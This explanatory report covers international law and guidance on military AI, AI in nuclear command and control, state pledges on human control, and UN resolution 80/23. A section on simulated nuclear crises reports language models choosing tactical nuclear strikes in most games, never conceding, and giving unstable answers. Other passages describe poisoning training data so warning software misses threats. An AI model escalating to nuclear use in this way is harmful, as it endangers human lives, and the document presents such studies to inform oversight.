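# International guidelines and norms for military and other high-stakes uses of AI

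## What the guidance covers, who writes it and what binds

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term to cover autonomous weapons, software that supports military decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Since about 2019, states, UN bodies and expert commissions have written a good deal of guidance on military AI. Other guidance covers civilian settings, such as hospitals and courts, where an error can kill someone or deprive them of liberty. Almost none of the military guidance is legally binding, but the older law of war is, and it applies to AI even though it doesn't mention it.

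In a hypothetical case, an officer in an operations room is using software that has combined drone video, phone signals and earlier intelligence reports and marked a house as an enemy command post. The people inside may leave in ten minutes. She can approve a strike, refuse it, or spend part of that time looking for a second source. Which rules apply to her?

### Three military uses

Her software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and offers assessments or options, such as proposed targets, to a human who decides. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body launched by the Netherlands, classifies these systems in *Responsible by Design* (2025) by whether they describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend what to do. Singapore's armed forces, for instance, are gradually fielding a command system that matches weapons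 to targets and proposes strike options.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. Such weapons need not contain AI, and some are old. Since the 1980s, more than 40 states have put close-in guns on their warships that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses each target.

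The guidance treats nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separately from both. NC3 is the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state relies on to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Most of what governments have said about AI in NC3 amounts to a demand that humans stay in control.

Diplomats handle these uses in separate forums, partly by design. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In practice, autonomous weapons and other military AI overlap. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a software update or a change of doctrine can turn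 an existing weapon into an autonomous one. An officer who approves a strike based only on the software's output has also become, in the ICRC's phrase, "a human rubber stamp". Such a strike differs little from an autonomous attack, but rules for autonomous weapons would probably not cover it because the officer formally made the decision.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties fight, whatever tools they use. Its rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions and in parallel customary law, which the ICRC notes covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds them.

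Three of these rules apply directly to the officer. Distinction allows her to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality rules out a strike, even on a real command post, if she should expect civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires her to take constant care to spare civilians, to do what is feasible to verify the target and choose means that reduce the harm, and to give warning where she can. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, these duties fall on those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, so they apply to both the officer and the crew that flies the mission. Protocol I also requires her to presume that a house is civilian if doubt remains about whether it is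 in military use.

None of this forbids the software. Some armed forces already compute expected civilian casualties, and commanders use the figure as one input when they judge proportionality. The ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools can help to spare civilians, but it worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which grows stronger under stress. Data that matched the battlefield in the first week may no longer match it once the enemy changes tactics, and where several systems feed one decision, an error in one can pass into the next. The ICRC therefore wants users to check a system's output against all other intelligence reasonably available, and never to base a legal assessment on the output alone. The check is useful only if the second source is independent, because a system that draws on the same faulty data will agree with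 the first.

There is a dispute over whether a person must make these judgements at all. The ICRC holds that the law requires human beings to determine whether an attack is lawful, and that the people using a system must comply with the law, since a system cannot. The precaution rules leave some room for another reading, that they require an analysis but do not specify who or what performs it. A machine that did the analysis equally well would then satisfy them. The Protocol's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" favours the ICRC because it seems to refer to people, but it does not settle the dispute, since somebody who programs and activates an autonomous weapon has also planned an attack. This dispute is one reason texts differ so much on human judgement and control, meaning the human involvement a text requires before or during the use of force.

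The officer's state has other duties before she sees the screen. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Targeting software is less obviously a "means or method" than a missile is. In the ICRC's view, states must review decision-support software when it forms part of a weapon system or of the process by which they expect to use one. It asks them only to consider reviewing other software that informs decisions to use force or detain people, as policy or good practice. The ICRC also wants a new review whenever a modification alters what the system does, which is a heavy demand for software that changes often. States conduct these reviews themselves, and Article 36 does not oblige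 them to publish the results.

If the strike is unlawful, the state is responsible for what its forces did. The officer may also be held responsible, as may her commander, who can be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack or for failing to prevent one that he knew or should have known about. In a May 2025 draft quoted by GC REAIM, delegations negotiating on autonomous weapons wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Responsibility is difficult to prove, however. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* that opaque systems can hamper investigations into alleged violations. An investigator would have to reconstruct what the software showed the officer, and why, before asking whether she was right to believe it.

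### Who writes the newer guidance

Only states can make a treaty. On autonomous weapons they work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the Group consists of state delegations that negotiate, not independent specialists. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript (2026). That report contains the elements text, a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that 128 states had agreed on the basics of defining and using these weapons. That is correct,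 but the states did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, and the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 left that open.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can act where the CCW is deadlocked. Its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, even when strongly worded. In 2025 it "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine that voted against.

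Such votes are an incomplete guide to states' positions. The United States had agreed with China in November 2024, as GC REAIM recounts, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so its vote against the resolution does not show that it rejects the idea. Positions also change quickly. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a broader military AI text in 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed it. A year later the United States voted against that text's successor in the full Assembly, where it passed by 167 votes to 5. Some UN documents on the subject are not decisions of states. The Secretary-General's June 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025), summarizes governments' submissions without prejudice to their positions.

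The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a mandate from states to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. Military lawyers take its interpretations of the law seriously, but it cannot make law. Its papers both describe existing law, such as the rule that an AI-enabled weapon must not be indiscriminate, and call for new law, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General repeated their joint call for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

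Independent commissions and research institutes have influence only through their arguments and their access. Only the Global Commission's chair and 17 commissioners are responsible for its report, although ministries from six countries commented on drafts. UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous institute inside the UN that depends on voluntary funding, and its authors state that their views are not the UN's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is outside the UN. These bodies draw on a fairly small group of people. Persi Paoli and Afina, who worked on UNIDIR's road map, also sat on the Global Commission's advisory group, and a SIPRI researcher and an ICRC representative sent comments on the commission's work. It is therefore safer to treat agreement among these bodies as the view of one professional community than as several independent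 findings.

Standards bodies write guidance for engineers. In 2024, a research group at the IEEE Standards Association, an international engineering body, published a framework that divides a military AI system's lifecycle into nine stages, from planning through design, testing and use to retirement. Several stages include testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and works in its intended use. The framework is a white paper, not yet a standard.

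### What each kind of text can require

The main difference between a political declaration and a resolution is that a government chooses to join a declaration. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026), have produced texts that states can choose to endorse. A state that endorses such a text supports it publicly but takes on no legal duty. Declarations and expert reports often also propose confidence-building measures, such as sharing information or opening a hotline, to lower the risk that states misread each other.

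| Kind of text | Example | Legal duty | How it can gain force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I | Yes, for the states that join | Already in force for its parties |
| General Assembly resolution | The 2025 text on AI in nuclear command | None | States can turn it into a treaty; votes can count as evidence of custom |
| Political declaration | REAIM summit texts | None | Governments can write it into national policy |
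| Expert recommendation | The reports of GC REAIM and UNIDIR | None | States or companies can adopt it |
| Technical standard | A future standard built on the IEEE framework | None by itself | A law or a purchase contract can require it |

Non-binding texts may also acquire some legal weight indirectly. States have a duty of due diligence, which GC REAIM interprets as requiring them to test their systems properly and to adopt best practices, technical guidelines and expert consensus as these emerge. Governments do not have to accept this interpretation, but if it is right, a voluntary guideline could in time help define what a binding duty requires.

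The rules that bind the officer with ten minutes are the long-standing ones on attacks, and her state had its own duty of review if it is a party to the Protocol. The elements text concerns a different class of system. A summit declaration may have influenced her training, but it is not legally binding.

### Five levels of adoption

Because so little of the guidance is binding, a list of supporters is weak evidence that anyone follows it. It helps to ask how far a specific rule has been put into practice, such as the rule that an operator must check a proposed target against a second source.

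1. A vote or endorsement: the officer's government backs a text containing the rule.
2. A published national policy: her defence ministry commits itself to the rule in public.
3. An internal procedure: an order, checklist or training course tells her to make the check.
4. Practice in operations: she and her colleagues do make it, with the clock running.
5. A check by outsiders: a court, an inspector or an independent auditor can find out whether they did.

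Most of Persi Paoli and colleagues' advice to states concerns the second and third levels. They recommend a strategy for AI in defence, then changes to doctrine, operating procedures and rules of engagement. The ICRC recommends after-action reviews, which would produce evidence at the fourth level if armed forces carried them out and let others see them. A state can also skip levels, for example by voting against a resolution but still having a strict procedure.

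Chemical weapons show how little can be inferred about the fourth level from the first. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a far stronger commitment than a vote for a resolution, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 of its production facilities. Yet the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that in September 2024 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons still could not regard Syria's declaration of its stocks as accurate and complete. That gap came to light because the convention provides for inspectors, which no text on military AI that states have adopted so far does.

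## Where AI enters nuclear command and what human control means there

Nuclear command systems have no outside inspectors either, and the nine states that own them publish little about how they work. The American system is the best described. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it would operate during an imagined Russian first strike, from the first ambiguous heat signature to the arming of a warhead.

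Automation entered nuclear command and early warning long before AI in the present sense. In the 1950s, the American SAGE network used large computers to turn radar returns into aircraft tracks, and by the 1970s satellites automatically detected the infrared signatures of missiles. Engineers wrote the rules for those machines. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses "AI" only for systems trained on large datasets. Mistakes by these trained systems are harder to foresee because nobody wrote the rules that produce them.

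### From the sensor to the launch

The chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that detect the missile itself. The United States wants a warning to rest on more than one independent source, since different kinds of sensor are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. AI could help distinguish a missile from space debris or a solar reflection, and Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms to pick out missile trajectories in clutter. Such software can raise a false alarm or miss a launch. Mennesson and Harjani also warn that an enemy who tampers with the training data could make it miss one particular threat, and that the flaw might go unnoticed until a crisis. The Pentagon is also adding many more satellites, some of which lack the nuclear certification of the older ones. How much their data should count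 in a nuclear warning is still an open question.

Officers then hold a series of scripted conferences, first to assess whether the signals indicate an attack, then to coordinate a response and finally to oversee the sending of orders. A missile from another continent may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and one from a submarine only a few. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". An obvious use is to merge the feeds from many sensors into one picture. But if one program combines satellite and radar data before an officer sees either, the two no longer serve as independent checks.

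Next the leader needs options. American planners keep a library of prepared strikes and can tailor new ones in a crisis. Software could estimate how an adversary would react to each option, or identify one the staff had missed. It could also assign high confidence to a wrong forecast that nobody has time to check.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures. But the US Strategic Command testimony he quotes refers to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so either he was looking for firmer plans or the intention was already there. He considers it all but certain that AI will enter indirectly. For example, a government analyst might use a chatbot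 to summarise reports, the summary might go into an assessment, and the assessment might shape the options given to the president, who might never learn that AI was involved.

The evidence for other countries is thinner. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources from all three countries discuss AI for early warning, command and targeting. The Russian sources describe AI as already in use for everyday decision support and as having a role in planning retaliation. Such writings are weak evidence of what a state has deployed.

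In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, authenticates his identity with codes on a card, and selects an option. AI can affect this decision even if no one automates any part of it. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after riding out the whole attack. A president who launches on warning depends heavily on sensors and software, whereas waiting for detonations would show whether the warning was true. The harm a faulty warning program can do therefore depends on nuclear strategy as well as on the program.

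The order goes out as a short encrypted message over several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute traffic faster than operators can. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous programs to defend critical military networks in general. If such a program were used in the nuclear network, an intruder who deceived it might delay or block a genuine order.

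At the weapons, two people must independently confirm the order and act on it, and electronic locks keep most American nuclear weapons from arming without authorisation. Designers made these locks slow to leave time for a last human check. AI might catch a forged authentication, but corrupted software could weaken the lock, and a program built for speed would work against that delay. Details of the modern locks are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what software they contain.

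### Two false alarms

In November 1979 a training tape error at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, made a simulated Soviet attack appear on live warning displays. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat and checked the alarm against radars and satellites, which the faulty data had not affected. Those sensors had detected nothing, and, as Hays notes, the officers never moved on to the missile attack conference.

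In the better-known Soviet alarm of September 1983, satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no second sensor that could check the warning in time. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, partly because he believed a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket engines.

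A programmer could write the 1979 check into software. Petrov's guess would be harder to automate, since somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. But he could have been wrong, and two alarms that ended well don't show that people are reliable in this job.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

Petrov's guess also fits the statistics of rare events, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning system observes 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and odd reflections, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them as attacks. Suppose also that it detects 99% of real attacks, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000.

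- False alarms per year: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1
- Real alarms per year: 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.000099 ÷ 1.000099, or about 1 in 10,000

An officer who sees an alarm from this system and has no other information should consider it almost certainly false, even though the system correctly classifies about 99.9% of harmless events and 99% of attacks.

The example leaves out the second sensor. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless events, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the two would raise a false alarm together only once in a thousand years, and about one joint alarm in eleven would be real. Software that processes both feeds, or an intruder with access to both, could remove most of that gain.

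It also leaves out crises. In a week when the chance of attack is 1 in 100, with the usual 19 or so harmless events, about one alarm in three from the single system would be real, so officers would be right to take alarms more seriously. But a crisis also produces more harmless events that look hostile, as armies disperse their missiles and hackers probe networks. Hays's scenario opens this way, with ambiguous heat readings after months of cyberattacks.

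Finally, no one could measure the 99%, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to test a warning system on. Designers have to rely on simulations, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations.

### Whether AI could lower the risk

The argument that AI could make nuclear command safer starts from the fact that people also make mistakes. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when nuclear risk is greatest. Hays adds that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences among more people. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks AI could strengthen human control in some contexts. France, Britain and the United States said they voted against the 2025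 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command partly because it omitted such benefits.

The invented numbers support part of this. If AI cut the rate of wrong flags tenfold, the system would raise one false alarm a decade instead of one a year. Still, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine, and the danger depends on both the number of false alarms and how often leaders act on them. If the system's better record made leaders more than ten times as likely to believe each alarm, the risk would rise. Nobody knows how much their trust would change, though automation bias would increase it.

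It is also uncertain whether leaders would gain extra time to decide. Faster processing helps only if they use the minutes it saves to think, and commanders might instead come to plan around a quicker decision.

Lin considers AI uses lower-risk when the stakes are small, there is commercial demand for the same technology, humans have time to review the output, there are clear criteria for judging it, and failures can be isolated and their effects limited. Early warning has high stakes, leaves little time for review, and is hard to evaluate because there are no real attacks to test it against. Work on warhead safety and security, where Shanahan expects clear value at little risk, meets the criteria better. The case for AI is therefore strongest for uses some distance from the launch decision.

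Shanahan also warns that if AI let one state track another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second state might doubt that its weapons would survive an attack, and both would have more reason to strike first. A government could therefore become less safe even if it made its own NC3 more accurate.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Outsiders can't test secret warning software, but they can test how commercial language models respond to a simulated nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

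Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

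Parts of the design favour escalation. The accident rule could make an action more severe but never milder, and accidents happened in 86% of the games. In some scenarios the instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again, and one leader's brief was to be unpredictable. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. No people played the same games, so we cannot tell whether experienced officers would have held back more. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

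A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. Versions with different countries and added sentences brought the total to 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

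The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted games in which nuclear use ever happened, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players moved in each turn. If every move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The deadlines, the accident rule, the presence of an opponent and the different model versions could explain the rest of the difference, but neither experiment shows how much each contributed.

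The models' answers were also unstable, which is more troubling for anyone who wants advice from them. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, against 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call that a bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Touchent's experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), varied only the language of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Touchent's game had only one nuclear power and no possible retaliation, so a launch always won. It therefore measures reluctance to use a winning weapon, which is quite different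 from judgement in a crisis.

The benchmark's multiple-choice questions left out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information, all of which a real adviser might suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. The benchmark had no human comparison group either. Both studies tested general models, whereas a ministry would add its own instructions, documents and tools. The results are a good reason to test any such system many times before an adviser relies on it, but they do not predict how a particular system would behave.

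### Three readings of human control

Governments that promise human control of nuclear weapons may mean quite different things by it. In 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use the weapons. A 2022 paper by France, Britain and the United States also covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole. On a plain reading, the three formulas apply differently to the same software.

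| What the software does | Control over the launch decision | Control over every critical action that informs or executes it | Control over all of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reports an attack to the leader with no human check | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Drafts strike options for the staff | Allowed | Allowed if people review them | Allowed under human oversight |
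| Reroutes a launch order around jamming | Allowed | Open to dispute | Allowed under human oversight |
| Schedules repairs to communication lines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under human oversight |

States have not agreed on any definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that, in practice, the phrase has historically meant a person who verified and analysed the warning data and dealt with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision. A pledge that covers only the launch decision leaves out the checking and troubleshooting that officers did in 1979.

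AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the narrow pledge was easy to make because no political leader would hand this decision to a machine. That is plausible for leaders who expect to survive long enough to decide. But a government that fears losing its leadership in a first strike has reason to consider automatic retaliation, and even the narrow pledge would require it to give up that option.

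Human control over every action that informs the decision would address the faulty warning and the misleading briefing, but much depends on which actions count as "critical". A chatbot's summary three steps removed from the president may not seem critical to anyone until it turns out to be wrong. Control over all of NC3 avoids arguments about which actions count, but leaves it vague what people must do. No one can check each radar return by hand, and Cold War early-warning radars already relied on automatic filtering. For much of the network, oversight can only mean that people test the software, monitor its performance and can switch it off.

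Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. A pledge that covers only the launch decision would not entitle the president to know about such use.

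## What states have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) have publicly promised to keep humans in control when AI is used in nuclear weapons systems. Their promises use two different wordings, and the one China and the United States share covers much less of those systems.

### The pledges and their wording

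In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Each government decides which actions are critical. The three states submitted the paper under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

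The narrower wording dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly later quoted these words.

The United States has endorsed both the narrower and the broader wording, but in resolution 80/23 of December 2025 the Assembly attributed the broader one to France and the United Kingdom alone. It gave no reason. The sponsors may have doubted that the new American administration stood by the 2022 paper, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they did cite Biden's narrower pledge with Xi.

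Congress has also made it national policy, in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This is a statement of policy, not a ban on any particular system. It deals mainly with what happens after the president has decided, so an AI summary that misled him beforehand would not obviously breach the act.

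| Text | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American working paper, 2022 | Every action "critical to informing and executing" the decision | None; a statement of policy |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | The same, in almost the same words | None; states may endorse it |
| China-US statement, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None; an affirmation by two leaders |
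| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Mainly the steps that carry out the decision | A policy in domestic law |
| India's explanation of vote, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None; a statement of position |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | All nuclear command systems (NC3) | None; a recommendation |

A public promise by one state can occasionally bind it legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended to be bound by them. A court would have to find the same intention in a state's promise about AI and nuclear weapons. A phrase such as "long-standing policy" makes that intention harder to find, because it suggests that the government is describing what it already does.

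### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India came closest to joining the four. On 3 November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript. This matches the China-US pledge in scope, but India described it as its position while explaining why it had abstained on resolution 80/23.

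Russia's position is less clear. The Global Commission counts it among the states that have committed themselves to human control, but the UN record does not support this. On 30 October 2025 the Russian delegate urged others to vote against the draft resolution. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), which is also machine-made, he argued that any commitments would be "speculative" until states agree on what "human control" means. The draft's sponsors were calling for more national declarations and had good reason to cite a Russian one, but they cited only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia named the same four when it spoke of existing commitments.

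Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, and the Commission may have had something like that in mind. But a rule about who holds the authority does not commit Russia to anything about the software that advises him. On this evidence, Russia should not count as a fifth state with a pledge.

Pakistan abstained on the resolution, and its reasons concerned the text's scope and nuclear secrecy more than whether humans or AI should decide to use nuclear weapons. Israel voted against the resolution. Its delegates explained their votes on five other nuclear texts on 30 October and 3 November, but not their vote on this one.

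North Korea, another opponent, used its time on 30 October to reject calls for its disarmament in three other resolutions. Its nuclear forces law of September 2022 suggests that it is unlikely to make a pledge. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" may mean only that officers would follow standing orders. The government could then claim that a human, the leader, had made the decision by approving the plan, perhaps years earlier. The China-US formula does not clearly rule out this claim, because it does not specify when the human has to decide.

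### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, and submitted the draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Bolivia and Brazil were among the later sponsors, according to the General Assembly catalogue. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

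The opening paragraphs of the preamble tie the subject to disarmament, stating that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use and that reducing risk is no substitute for elimination. Zimbabwe's explanation of its vote suggests why the sponsors needed this language. Its delegate supported human control but insisted that the vote did not authorise anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

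Two paragraphs then set out the dangers. The Assembly worries that AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to decide. It also worries about malfunction, intrusion and hallucinations, which are false outputs stated as fact. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws. It thought the drafters had mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI, and had perhaps implied that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The paragraph also wrongly lists automation bias among the things that affect training data and algorithms, when it is a habit of the people who use AI.

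The preamble notes the existing pledges and closes with AI's possible benefits, but mentions only those for disarmament, such as better verification. It leaves out the argument that AI could make warning systems more accurate.

Four operative paragraphs follow.

Under paragraph 1, human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", must continue until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This demand is broader than the resolution's title because "including" extends it to systems without AI, such as a warning computer that runs on rules written in the 1970s. The paragraph does not define control or oversight, or name who must maintain them.

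In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have no public policy on the subject to issue one that affirms human control over AI-enabled systems and puts it into practice. The policy should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It is unclear how much "initiate" excludes. A satellite alarm that calls officers into a conference in some sense starts a decision process, but the sponsors presumably did not mean to forbid that.

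The same paragraph asks these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. In terms of the five levels of adoption, the Assembly is asking for a published policy and an internal procedure, but not for a check by outsiders. It is also somewhat unclear which states the request covers. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the NPT recognises. India is not one of the five but calls itself a nuclear-weapon state. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can easily take the request as not applying to it.

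Paragraph 3 stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, the 81st.

Mexico told the First Committee that its draft resolution had no budgetary cost and set up no new process. That probably made it easier to support, but it also meant the draft provided for little follow-up. Switzerland complained that the text did not say concretely how the work should continue. By contrast, the broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted on the same day provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, which delegates had agreed would last three days.

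### The vote and the reasons for it

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November 2025, but it must have come earlier, because delegations were already explaining their votes on 3 November. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic was the only one of them that had not voted against the draft in committee, judging by the list of votes in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows UN disarmament meetings.

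Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. All 118 states that supported it lack their own nuclear command systems. No state that could put the demand into practice has therefore reached even the weakest of the five levels of adoption, a vote in favour. The resolution is also weak evidence of customary law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that earlier General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short of establishing a rule, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

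France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly explained that they could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar, according to a paper by Mennesson and Harjani published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The text does leave out those benefits, but paragraph 1 would not stop a state from using AI in a warning system under human oversight. The objection is therefore more about the text's balance than about anything it would prohibit.

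The text's limited attention to AI's benefits can't fully explain the three votes against it, because other governments raised the same complaint and didn't vote against it. Australia wanted more about the opportunities but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

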